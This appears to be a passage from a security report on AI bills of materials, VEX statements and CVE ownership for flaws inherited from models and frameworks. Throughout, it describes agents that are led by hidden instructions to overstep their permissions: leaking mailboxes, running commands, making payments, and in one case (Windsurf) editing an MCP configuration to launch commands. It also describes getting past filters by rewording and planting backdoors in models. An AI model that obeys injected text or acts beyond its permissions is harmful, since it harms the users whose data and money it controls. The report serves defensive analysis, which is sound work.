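An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) for a product that contains a foundation model would list components such as its web framework and encryption library, but might leave out the model. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) adds the models, the datasets behind them and the services they depend on. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, also include settings such as the quantisation level, which is useful because a quantised copy can have a flaw that was not visible in the original.

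In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an AI bill of materials must include or accompany a full software bill of materials. The latter would cover the software that connects an agent to its tools. Without it, an owner could trace a backdoor in a model but not a framework flaw like the one in Llama Stack.

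### The G7 list

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which represents the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the AI BOM, when and with which tool; how components depend on or derive from one another |
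| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, version, producer and components; how data moves, including to external services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, description, training and licence; a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, including tools, and hardware |
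| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The parent model, the one someone adapted to make this model, has no element of its own. The working group mentions it under the model's description, alongside capabilities and limitations, so a supplier could name it in a paragraph that software can't easily search. The dependency relationship in the metadata cluster is more promising, because it can record that one component is "largely derived" from another.

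Tools appear only among the examples of system components and infrastructure software, and access controls only among the examples of security controls. B's AI BOM could therefore list a tool for sending email and mention role-based access without stating that the assistant is allowed to read the whole mailbox and email anyone. The working group considered an element for autonomy and acknowledged that it could help in assessing the impact of a compromise, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently. The list also has no element for the system prompt.

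The list is voluntary, and the working group says it creates no requirements or standards. Friedman and Leiserson object that a list of "minimum" elements can hardly serve as a baseline if nobody has to provide them. They also consider elements such as security controls too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Their own draft is shorter, but it gives the parent model a separate field and distinguishes the organisation that created a model from the one that supplied it. That distinction would help the maker of B if it bought access from a company hosting somebody else's model.

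### The general list and the file formats

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner agencies, replaced a 2021 US government list on 29 July 2026. The new list has 17 data fields for all kinds of software, and none is specific to AI.

| Information | G7 list for AI | CISA's general list |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Yes | Yes, if the author lists the model as a component |
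| Parent model | In the description or as a dependency relationship | No dedicated field |
| Training datasets | Yes | No dedicated field; authors may leave out non-code files |
| External services | Yes, under data flow | Yes, if the author lists them as components |
| Tools | Yes, as system components or infrastructure software | Only as software components |
| Permissions | Only through a description of access controls | No |
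| Autonomy | No | No |

CISA defines a dependency as a component another component needs to operate. A fine-tuned model runs without the original model, so the original isn't a dependency under this definition. But a footnote suggests that authors list code copied from another project as if it were a local version of that project. If SGLang's developers had done this, a search for vLLM would have found the vulnerable file they had adapted from it. The same approach would suit fine-tuned models, although the footnote discusses only code.

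The general list is stricter than the G7's about missing information, which the author should identify as either unknown or deliberately withheld. Each new version of a product should also have a new SBOM.

Suppliers can use either of two common file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and Friedman and Leiserson report that the maintainers of both have added support for models, datasets and lineage. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, found that the AI extensions were still limited. CycloneDX recorded a dataset as a component of type "data", and SPDX recorded it as an ordinary file or package. Both formats could attach a CVE to a software package, but neither linked the CVE to models trained or run with that package. The authors were promoting a rival format, which uses digital signatures to link data, code, weights and finished systems, so they had a reason to emphasise these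 gaps.

### Following a flaw to deployment B

Ancestry records matter most for flaws that only some models have. A backdoor, for example, affects only the poisoned model and perhaps its descendants. But B's owner can assume that B is susceptible to prompt injection, whatever its parent is.

Suppose a developer publishes a base model's weights and another firm fine-tunes them on business correspondence. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned copy and sells access to it, and the maker of B builds on that service. A researcher then finds a backdoor in the base model. The company that uses B can trace the flaw only if every firm in between has recorded which model it used.

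| Who keeps the record | What it has to contain |
|---|---|
| Firm that fine-tuned the model | The base model's name and version, as the parent |
| Hosting company | The fine-tuned model and version that it runs |
| Maker of B | The hosting service and the model behind it |
| Company that uses B | The version of B it has installed, with the maker's AI BOM |

A hash can't replace these names. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so a search for the base model's hash would find only exact copies. The maker of B also can't calculate a hash for the hosted model, because it never has the file. The G7 group and CISA tell authors to mark the hash as unknown in that situation.

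If all four records exist, the company learns that B descends from a model with a backdoor. Somebody still has to test whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, and the supplier can report the result in a VEX statement.

### Where the trail breaks

The hosting company may let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that it can later point to a newer version. B's AI BOM could then stay the same while B's model changes. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. It suggests suppliers could provide snapshots through an interface that customers' software can query. The maker of B could also request a fixed version, if the host offers one, and log which model processes each request. In Anthropic's coding tests, an AI BOM that listed only Fable 5.1 would have omitted Opus 4.8, the model the successful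 attacks reached.

Tracing a model's lineage can also fail because a supplier won't disclose a parent model. Friedman and Leiserson write that the developers of many of the largest commercial foundation models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record the gap. CISA distinguishes unknown from withheld information, and the difference affects what the maker of B can do. If the hosting company is withholding the parent's name, the maker can ask for it, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. If the hosting company doesn't know the name, the maker has to test the model or choose another.

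A merged model can have many parents, and the person who merged them may not know where each came from. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of weights and estimates how much each parent contributed to a merged model. It cites at least ten papers on signs of ancestry that survive changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Distillation is probably harder to detect this way, because the student model may not contain any of the teacher's weights. The maker of B can't use the tool unless the hosting company provides the weights.

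The tool's designers considered a false accusation worse than a missed parent. That is sensible when the result could start a dispute over who copied whose model. A security team looking for a backdoor would probably prefer the opposite, because an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed ancestor.

Even a complete trail identifies only the product, not a customer's installation of it. Two companies could have the same AI BOM for B even if one lets it send mail freely and the other requires approval. Friedman and Leiserson add that some agents start up for one task, use delegated authority and outside tools, and then cease to exist. An AI BOM can't capture what such an agent could do at a given moment. B's owner therefore needs a separate record of B's tools, permissions, approval steps and system prompt, which staff update whenever any of these change. The AI BOM helps the owner find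 the affected product, but most of the values for rescoring come from the separate record.

### How complete the records are

The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected data on 1,922,385 models there in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a parent model, and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models that named no parent were original models that had none.

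*modelDNA* cites other researchers' finding that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. It also notes that the field is optional and nobody verifies it, so even a named parent may be wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) mentions a study of 1.82 million models, 96% of which had at least one critical piece of information missing or incorrect.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how complete AI BOMs are when software generates them from this information. They ran OWASP's generator on models with more than 100 downloads and obtained 97,940 AI BOMs. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

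| Information | Share of AI BOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | 0% |

The scores are a poor guide to whether anyone could trace an inherited flaw. A fifth of the available points are for basic fields such as the file format's version, which every AI BOM had. Almost every AI BOM also got credit for a description, though only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. None of the fields in the study's results records the parent model. Many of the top-scoring AI BOMs were for quantised copies of well-known models, for which the parent is particularly important.

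Some of the gaps may come from the tool that generated the files. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information could affect which fields appear. Radanliev and colleagues note that different SBOM generators often produce different results from the same software.

The last link, from a model to an application, is easier to recover when the application's code is public. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of models, checked whether the code loaded them, and found 167,959 applications that did. Nobody outside the company could do this for B if B's code is private. The same study found that only 5.75% of applications kept the copyright notice of a model that had supplied one properly. This suggests that many developers don't carry information about a model into their products,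 although a copyright notice is not an inventory.

More than half a million models on Hugging Face already name a parent model that anyone can search for, and a company can demand better records from its suppliers than it would find on a public site. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that AI BOM standards will remain "theoretical concepts" until someone can reliably recover missing model metadata.

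There is much less evidence about what companies do internally. Friedman and Leiserson call practical implementation "nascent". They point to several commercial services and at least two open-source projects that create AI BOMs. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to use AI BOMs internally, but they don't estimate how many companies do. The tools are also at an early stage. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that generates AI BOMs in the SPDX format, but its developers have yet to test it with their industrial partner. Radanliev and colleagues evaluated their tool in a simulated research environment, using a model that predicts cancer outcomes.

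Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers could start before everyone agrees on a list. A contract could require suppliers to know what their products contain and to answer questions about particular components. The company buying B could then ask whether the assistant uses the backdoored base model or anything derived from it. The company would have to rely on the supplier's word, because the supplier would keep the records.

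## Stating whether an inherited flaw affects a product

A company that learns its email assistant (B) contains a flawed model or framework still has to find out whether the flaw affects the assistant. The supplier could answer each customer separately or publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable claim about whether a known vulnerability affects a given product, and why.

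VEX is mainly meant to save people work. The *VEX one page summary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency where work on VEX began, explains that a component's flaw is often harmless in the finished product, for instance because the product has other protections. Without a statement from the supplier, every customer would have to find this out for themselves.

### What a statement contains

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires each statement to give one status for one vulnerability in one or more products.

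| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Nobody needs to do anything about the vulnerability in this product | A standard justification or a written explanation, called an impact statement |
| Affected | The author recommends action | An action statement, which should describe how to remove or reduce the danger |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing |
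| Under investigation | The author hasn't reached a conclusion | Nothing, but the status should change when the investigation ends |

A flaw can affect a component without affecting the product that contains it. If the supplier has published no statement, the customer can't infer whether the product is affected, because VEX has no default status.

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five standard justifications for "not affected":

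- Component not present: the product doesn't include the vulnerable component.
- Vulnerable code not present: the product includes the component but not the faulty code, perhaps because the compiler removed it.
- Vulnerable code not in execute path: the faulty code is there, but the product never runs it. Programs that used the OpenSSL encryption library only to generate random numbers were safe from its Heartbleed flaw for this reason.
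- Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary: the code runs, but an attacker can't use it without exploiting at least one other vulnerability.
- Inline mitigations already exist: a built-in protection completely prevents the attack, and neither the attacker nor the user can turn it off.

CISA has archived this document, but security tools still use the five justifications. The documentation for DevGuard, one of these tools, advises users to consider the justifications in order because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify.

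The supplier usually writes the statement, but a researcher or a customer can too. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes whether and when to issue one as a business decision for most suppliers. Readers are free to reject a statement they don't believe.

Authors can write VEX statements in three main formats. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), an international standard since 2025, is for complete security advisories. CycloneDX also holds bills of materials, so a supplier can use one format for the list of components and the statements about them. OpenVEX is only for VEX statements. An example from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes the CVE, the product, the status, the justification, and an explanation that the program doesn't read untrusted files of the dangerous type.

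### A framework flaw

Suppose the maker of B built the assistant on Llama Stack but runs the model on AWS Bedrock instead of Meta's default inference server, which contains CVE-2024-50050. The maker could state that B is not affected because the vulnerable code is not in the execute path, and explain that B sends every request to Bedrock and never starts the default server.

An engineer with access to the software can check this claim by reading the configuration, confirming that nothing is listening on the vulnerable socket, and logging which code loads while the assistant runs. The engineer must also consider whether an attacker could make B run the vulnerable code, since CISA warns that attackers may be able to divert a program from its usual path. If customers can switch B back to Meta's default code on a settings page, the maker shouldn't issue the statement.

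A firewall can support a "not affected" status only if it is part of the product. CISA's example is a device with the EternalBlue flaw, which attackers reach through particular network ports. The device is not affected if its built-in firewall blocks those ports and the user can't change the settings. A customer who installs a separate firewall can lower the CVSS score for their own installation, but the supplier can't rely on that firewall in a statement about the product.

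A true statement about whether a flaw affects a product can still mislead. Sarathi-Serve contained a copy of the unsafe code behind the Llama Stack CVE, but that copy had no CVE of its own when Oligo reported it. The maker of a product built on Sarathi-Serve could therefore have truthfully declared "component not present" for the Llama Stack CVE, and a customer searching by CVE would have found only that reassuring statement.

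### Testing the justifications on a model-level flaw

The five justifications are much harder to apply to the hidden-instruction flaw in deployments A to D. We assume for now that the flaw has an identifier.

| Justification | Could it apply? |
|---|---|
| Component not present | Only if the product uses a model without the flaw |
| Vulnerable code not present | No; nobody can identify and remove a part of the weights that makes the model follow hidden instructions |
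| Vulnerable code not in execute path | No; the model runs on every request |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | Only if attackers can't write anything the model reads |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Only if built-in protections prevent all the harm, even when the model follows the instruction |

"Component not present" is the wrong choice for a supplier that uses a hosted model, even though the weights are on somebody else's servers. The supplier's product acts on the model's output, so the flaw reaches the product's users just as it would from a private copy.

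Suppliers are most likely to misuse the last justification. CISA requires complete prevention, and filters such as Anthropic's probes only lower an attack's chance of success. CISA judges prevention by "known attack vectors", so a supplier could satisfy part of the definition by citing a test in which every known attack failed. But the definition also requires that attackers be unable to get around the protection, and they can reword an instruction until it passes a filter. An approval step fails this requirement too, because the user can approve a harmful action.

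Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains that the company uses the justification "inline mitigations already exist" when it has patched a flaw in one of its software images, because some scanners handle the "fixed" status inconsistently. This could add to the confusion, since a customer who sees the same justification on B can't tell from it alone whether the supplier has repaired the flaw or added a filter.

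### Statements for A to D

The suppliers of the four products could write the following statements.

| Deployment | Status | Explanation or recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| A: chat window | Not affected, under certain conditions | A hidden instruction can't disclose private data or cause an action, because this version has no tools, memory or private data. It can still make a reply misleading. |
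| B: email assistant | Affected | A stranger's email can make the assistant disclose the mailbox. Turn off sending, or allow it only to approved recipients. |
| C: coding agent | Affected | Text in an imported project can make the agent run commands as the developer. Run it on an isolated machine with no credentials. |
| D: purchasing agent | Affected | Text on a supplier's page can trigger a payment. Pay only approved suppliers and lower the spending limit. |

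Calling A "not affected" is defensible only if the identifier refers to a harmful result, such as disclosing data or taking an unauthorised action. The missing tool prevents one consequence of the flaw, but the model still follows the hidden instruction. If the identifier refers to that behaviour, A is affected like the other three.

The chat window must also have no hidden way to act. It must not be able to load images from outside websites, keep notes between conversations or pass its replies to another program, and users must not be able to turn these features on. For example, Grok's wallet was emptied because another agent acted on its public replies.

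A misleading reply must do no serious harm when the product is used as intended. A chat window that nurses use for dosing instructions would not meet this condition. The supplier must make the same judgement as the owner who had to choose between CVSS scores of 0.0 and 5.1 for A.

Even if A meets all these conditions, none of the standard justifications fits it well. One of CISA's examples of an inline mitigation is a component whose output and effects are verifiable, and A's user can verify a summary by comparing it with the original document. But the user may not bother, so this check doesn't completely prevent harm. The supplier would do better to omit the justification and write an impact statement that lists the conditions.

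However, software can't easily act on a written explanation. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking vulnerabilities, marks a finding "out of scope" if the author gives no justification. It copies the explanation into the finding's description, but a security team that hides out-of-scope findings may never read the conditions.

To claim "not affected" for B, C or D, a supplier would need evidence that the product prevents harm even when the attack on the model succeeds. The supplier could test this by replacing the model with a script that always issues the attacker's commands, so that the result doesn't depend on how often the attack succeeds. B would have to block mail to unapproved recipients, as well as links and images that could carry data out. C would have to keep the commands from reaching credentials, the network and any code that other people will use. D's payment system would have to check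 the payee, amount and goods against an order that a person had placed.

Products that passed these tests would be much less capable than B to D, and they could still produce misleading text. The supplier also has to make sure customers can't loosen the restrictions. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) allows only one status per vulnerability for each version of a product, so if some customers let B send mail freely, its maker has to list that version as affected. A customer with a locked-down installation could write a separate statement for internal use.

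The other two statuses have narrower uses. A supplier could claim "fixed" after closing a specific route by which prompt injection was leaking data, but not for prompt injection in general. "Under investigation" suits a backdoor in B's base model while the maker tests whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning.

### Flaws without an identifier

Every VEX statement must refer to exactly one vulnerability by an identifier, but many model-level flaws have no CVE, and NVIDIA thinks most of these flaws shouldn't get a CVE. CISA lets the writer of a statement invent an identifier if they include or link to a description, so the maker of B could write a valid statement about a flaw that nobody else has catalogued.

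But nobody else would use the same identifier. The model's developer and the maker of C might each invent their own, and a customer's software couldn't match the three identifiers to one flaw. A CVE for a single product doesn't help either. EchoLeak's CVE covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the maker of B could truthfully state that B is not affected by it, even if a stranger's email could make B leak data in the same way.

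*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate database that would give each AI vulnerability an "AI-CVE ID". Each entry would include details of the model, the cause of the flaw and the affected products. The paper's example is an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The ID would provide a shared label, but VEX statements depend on linking a reported vulnerability to specific products, and according to the paper, this may need further research. The paper describes a design and does not report a working database.

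Someone would also have to decide how much one identifier covers. If it covered prompt injection in general, almost every product built on a language model would permanently count as affected. An identifier for each malicious sentence would be useless because attackers can always write another. Backdoors are easier to define, since researchers can name the poisoned model and the trigger.

### Using records of what ran

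Suppliers can't investigate every flaw by hand, so researchers have tried to generate VEX statements from records of a program's behaviour. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, describe a system that asks three questions about each known vulnerability:

1. Does the product contain the vulnerable component?
2. Did the component run?
3. Do the network rules, permissions and other restrictions allow the attack?

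The system declares the product affected only if all three answers are yes. For example, suppose an agent includes a vulnerable library for connecting to websites. If the agent's network rules block all outgoing connections, the system declares the agent not affected. If the records show the agent making such connections, the system declares the same agent affected.

The test used about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real software images and public inventories and 38% synthetic. It compared the system with the usual method of matching a list of components against vulnerability databases.

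| Measure | Matching a list | Using run-time records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of "affected" results that were correct | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall: share of affected cases found | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1: combined measure of precision and recall | 0.78 | 0.93 |

"Correct" here means consistent with the system's own rules, because the study had no independent list of which vulnerabilities attackers could exploit. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of feasibility. The figures also don't fit together well. They report 37% to 42% fewer false alarms in medium and large workloads, but the change in precision and recall implies a reduction of almost 90%.

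It is more worrying that the rules tended to declare products "not affected" when the researchers deleted some of the run-time records. This is the less cautious choice for a security team, although the paper calls it conservative and a "reliable safety floor". The "under investigation" status exists for such cases, but the system's final classification doesn't use it.

The experiment covered vulnerabilities in the software around the model, such as the libraries that run it, and did not test whether a model follows hidden instructions. About 22% of the items were specific to AI, including models, prompts and tool connections, and the extra information changed the result for 31% of the AI-specific cases. But the researchers excluded the model's output, partly so that repeated runs would give identical results, and left malicious prompts for future work.

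Records of past behaviour are also weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. Suppose the coding agent (C) never connects to an outside server during a week of normal work. A hidden instruction could still make it connect the next day, because the attacker influences which tools the agent uses. The records would support "not affected" only if a network rule made the connection impossible.

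In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) tested a related system in three controlled research environments. The jobs were ordinary data analysis in R and Python, such as anonymising data and fitting a regression. The system's "agents" were rule-based programs, so this experiment didn't test a language model's behaviour either. The VEX results matched every time the researchers repeated the jobs, which shows that the system was consistent but not that it was correct.

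This version uses "under investigation" when the records are inconclusive. It also divides "affected" into "mitigated" and "requires review", which would suit an email assistant with a filter better than "not affected" does. The system shows these results to a reviewer but doesn't yet block jobs based on them.

Radanliev and colleagues also report that one scan found a vulnerability in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, while a scan based on the software bill of materials found none. The two scans had covered different sets of installed packages. An automatic system that relied only on the second scan could have wrongly declared the product "not affected" without checking the vulnerable copy.

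### AIVEX

Devashri Datta, an independent security researcher, wants statements to include possible consequences for people's safety. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* describes her proposed extension to CycloneDX, which would add fields for the model's origin, how it can be attacked while running, its safety role and the stage of the AI lifecycle. A person would first assess the safety context, including the real-world consequences and how the deployment changes the chance of an attack. AIVEX would then turn this assessment into a decision such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor".

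Datta compares a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in an office dashboard with one scored 5.2 in a warehouse robot's sensors. A team that sorts by score would fix the dashboard first, although the robot could injure someone. Information about where a model is deployed could also distinguish a chat window that nurses use for doses from one that summarises meeting notes.

AIVEX was still a proposal in mid-2026. Datta said the CycloneDX working group had it "under active consideration", and that the software company Flexera had adopted her method for assessing safety context. SecurityWeek reports no test of whether AIVEX leads to better decisions. AIVEX wouldn't supply a missing identifier, and an assessor using it could still be wrong about whether a filter makes a product safe.

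### False reassurance and wasted effort

The case for frequent use of "not affected" is strongest for framework flaws. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components aren't exploitable in that product. If that is roughly right, a company that treated them all as exploitable would waste 19 of every 20 investigations, and might reach the exploitable one late. An engineer can often check that a product never runs the faulty code, so a well-supported "not affected" statement saves a lot of work at little risk.

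The balance is different for prompt injection. The 95% estimate doesn't apply, because the model runs in every product built on it. A false "not affected" status could also lead a customer to remove the flaw from its queue while an attacker can still reach the mailbox or the payment credential. Suppliers have a commercial reason to prefer that status, and customers often can't inspect a hosted product to check it.

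Calling B to D affected should give their owners relatively little extra work, because restrictions on sending mail, running commands or making payments protect against many different injected instructions. An owner who has already applied these restrictions could check a new statement fairly quickly. But suppliers shouldn't issue a new statement for every variation of the attack, or customers may start to ignore the statements.

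For A, repeated "affected" statements would mostly waste the owner's time, so the conditional "not affected" is reasonable if the supplier states the conditions prominently. A customer should still reject that statement if the supplier's only evidence is that a filter blocked every attack in a test.

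## Who should own and rate an inherited flaw

Someone has to decide who owns a flaw before the maker of the email assistant (B) can state whether the flaw affects its product. Ownership usually determines who assigns the CVE, who publishes the first score and who has to produce a fix. The owner of the hidden-instruction flaw could be the model's developer, the maintainer of the framework that connects the model to its tools, or the deployer. "Deployer" covers both B's maker, who chooses the tools, and the company that uses B and decides what the tools can reach.

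### The case for each owner

Only the developer can change the weights of a hosted model, and an improvement reaches every customer. If deployers owned every inherited flaw, developers would have less reason to keep improving their models. But no developer has removed the weakness, so one that accepted ownership of it would have a vulnerability it could not close.

The maintainer of a framework sets the defaults, which many builders never change. If the framework requires approval before running a command, a builder has to remove that protection deliberately. Without that default, the builder has to notice that the protection is missing. But a strict default can break products that need more freedom.

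The deployer grants the permissions and is the only one who knows what they are. Participants at the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery stressed that exploitability, exposure and an organisation's circumstances matter more as the number of reports grows. That is a good reason to let deployers set priorities, but they may not be able to fix the flaw. The company using B, for example, can restrict what the assistant sends but can't retrain the model or rewrite the framework.

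### What counts as a vulnerability

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign CVEs, must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

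B meets this definition easily, because a stranger can read a mailbox that only its user is supposed to read. The model alone is a harder case, because CNAs shouldn't treat behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, and a model has nothing to disclose until somebody connects it to data. This supports NVIDIA's view that CVEs belong to frameworks and applications. However, a CNA can't refuse a CVE just because the flaw is in a model, since the rules forbid basing the decision solely on the type of technology, including AI.

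Several other rules bear on agents, although the Program didn't write them specifically for AI.

| Situation | Likely result under the rules |
|---|---|
| An attacker rewords an instruction to get past B's filter | No separate vulnerability, because such filters are inherently imperfect |
| B sends mail without approval by default, and its documentation doesn't mention this | Vulnerability in B |
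| A customer turns off B's approval step, and the documentation explains the danger | No vulnerability |
| Somebody plants a backdoor in B's base model | The CNA may treat it as a vulnerability |
| A company builds an agent for its own staff and never releases it | No CVE, even if the agent is vulnerable |

The rule on filters has an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective". A researcher who got past a filter almost every time could argue that the exception applies. The rule on backdoors fits NVIDIA's exception for deliberately poisoned models. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a CVE so that people at least have a common name for the problem.

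### One CVE or one for each product

The rules also cover a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE. If not, a single CVE covers them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate CVEs.

The number of CVEs for the hidden-instruction flaw therefore depends on whether anyone can use the model securely. A builder can, by giving it nothing to disclose and no means of acting, as in the chat window (A). On that reading, B, C and D should each have a CVE. Someone who thinks a useful agent needs private data, outside text and a way to act might conclude that no one can build a secure agent with the model, and would ask for one CVE for the model. Another rule requires products that share the same vulnerable code to share a CVE. A CNA could extend this rule to products that share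 a model, but it would first have to decide whether weights are code.

The CVE records discussed so far name products as the affected software. EchoLeak's record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, and CVE-2026-30615, for a prompt injection attack that runs commands on a developer's computer, lists the coding tool Windsurf. Two examples can't rule out that a CNA has assigned a CVE to a model for prompt injection, but they match the view of the CVE Program's AI Working Group, which has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVEs. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

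Assigning a CVE to each product also tends to improve the first score, because B's maker knows what the assistant can do. It would make sense for the model's developer to publish how often attacks succeed against each version, for B's maker to score the losses under the default settings, and for the customer to adjust those scores. Scorers could still disagree, as they did about the copies of the Llama Stack flaw.

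### Who decides when the supplier objects

The CVE Program gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a CVE. This is often the product's supplier, which may prefer not to have a vulnerability. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- If it is public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must have another CNA assign the CVE within a further 72 hours.
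- If it isn't public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who reported it has to use the Program's dispute process.
- If it isn't public and the supplier accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign a CVE, another CNA with suitable scope can do so.

The supplier therefore gets the first chance to handle a flaw but can't block others from acting on it. If B's maker is a CNA and finds a flaw in the framework it uses, it must notify the framework's maintainer and, if the maintainer is also a CNA, give the maintainer the first chance to handle it. The maintainer must publish its vulnerability information where anyone can read it, but the rules don't require it to contact every builder who uses the framework.

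A CNA that specialises in agents could help when a supplier has no CNA of its own or doesn't respond. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, became a CNA in 2026, but its initial scope covers only its own software tools, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). It can't assign a CVE to another company's agent unless the CVE Program approves a wider scope. The Alliance was also organising research into how to coordinate vulnerabilities specific to agents.

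The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies whose models find large numbers of vulnerabilities. It supplements the existing rules and doesn't settle whether a weakness in one of those models should have a CVE.

### How Model Context Protocol software launches local servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that it was donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. An MCP client, such as a coding agent, gets each tool from a program called a server. When the server is on the user's own machine, the client starts it as follows:

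1. The client reads a command and its arguments from a configuration.
2. It runs the command, often with the same permissions as the client itself.
3. The two programs exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), a channel between programs on one machine.

An attacker who can change the configuration can replace the command in step 1 with any other. In 2026 the security firm OX Security reported this as a vulnerability in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries builders use to add MCP to their products. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, describes how the attack worked on Windsurf. A developer visited the attacker's website, where a hidden instruction led the model to edit the local MCP configuration. Windsurf applied the edit and ran the new command without asking for approval.

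OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the fault is in the SDKs because every builder inherits the behaviour, often without knowing it. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They repeatedly asked Anthropic for a fix at the source, such as allowing only approved commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic regards the launch method as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. LangChain and Microsoft also told the researchers the behaviour was by design.

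### The arguments about MCP

Supporters of the design want the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to remain a general standard that doesn't restrict what builders can launch. MCP's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious server can already run any code once someone starts it. The maintainers warn that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and leave isolation to deployments that run servers with reduced privileges.

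The policy answers a different complaint from OX's. Its summary discusses a client and a server that attack each other, while in the Windsurf case an outsider's text decided which program the client would start. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is more relevant. It requires clients that offer one-click setup of local servers to show the user the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. The maintainers also recommend, but don't require, that clients run servers in a sandbox.

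The security vendor ARMO defends MCP by comparing it with older developer tools. Opening a project with a Dev Container configuration in VS Code can run a command on the developer's machine, and the Docker command-line program will run an executable placed in its plug-in folder. ARMO argues that if OX is right about MCP, the Jupyter programming environment has had an unpatched vulnerability for a decade. ARMO considers the Dev Container behaviour worse than MCP's, because MCP requires approval for each server and a restart.

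Windsurf required neither, so ARMO's defence depends on what the client does. The comparison also shows only that the pattern is common. Attackers have usually had to persuade a person to open a project or install a file, but an agent that reads websites and edits its own configuration can carry out the attack without the person noticing.

A change to the SDKs would protect a downstream product only after its builder installed the new version, so OX overstates the effect when it says the change would protect every downstream product instantly. A list of approved commands can also fail. In the agent framework Upsonic, OX found that an attacker could get round such a list by putting the attack in the arguments of an approved command.

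The maintainers have the better case on ownership. A builder can use MCP securely by fixing the command in advance and never letting outside text change it, so the CVE rules favour a separate identifier for each vulnerable product. But OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures about one pattern, which is a good argument for a safer default. A maintainer can reasonably add a protection without admitting that its absence was a vulnerability.

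### What downstream projects did

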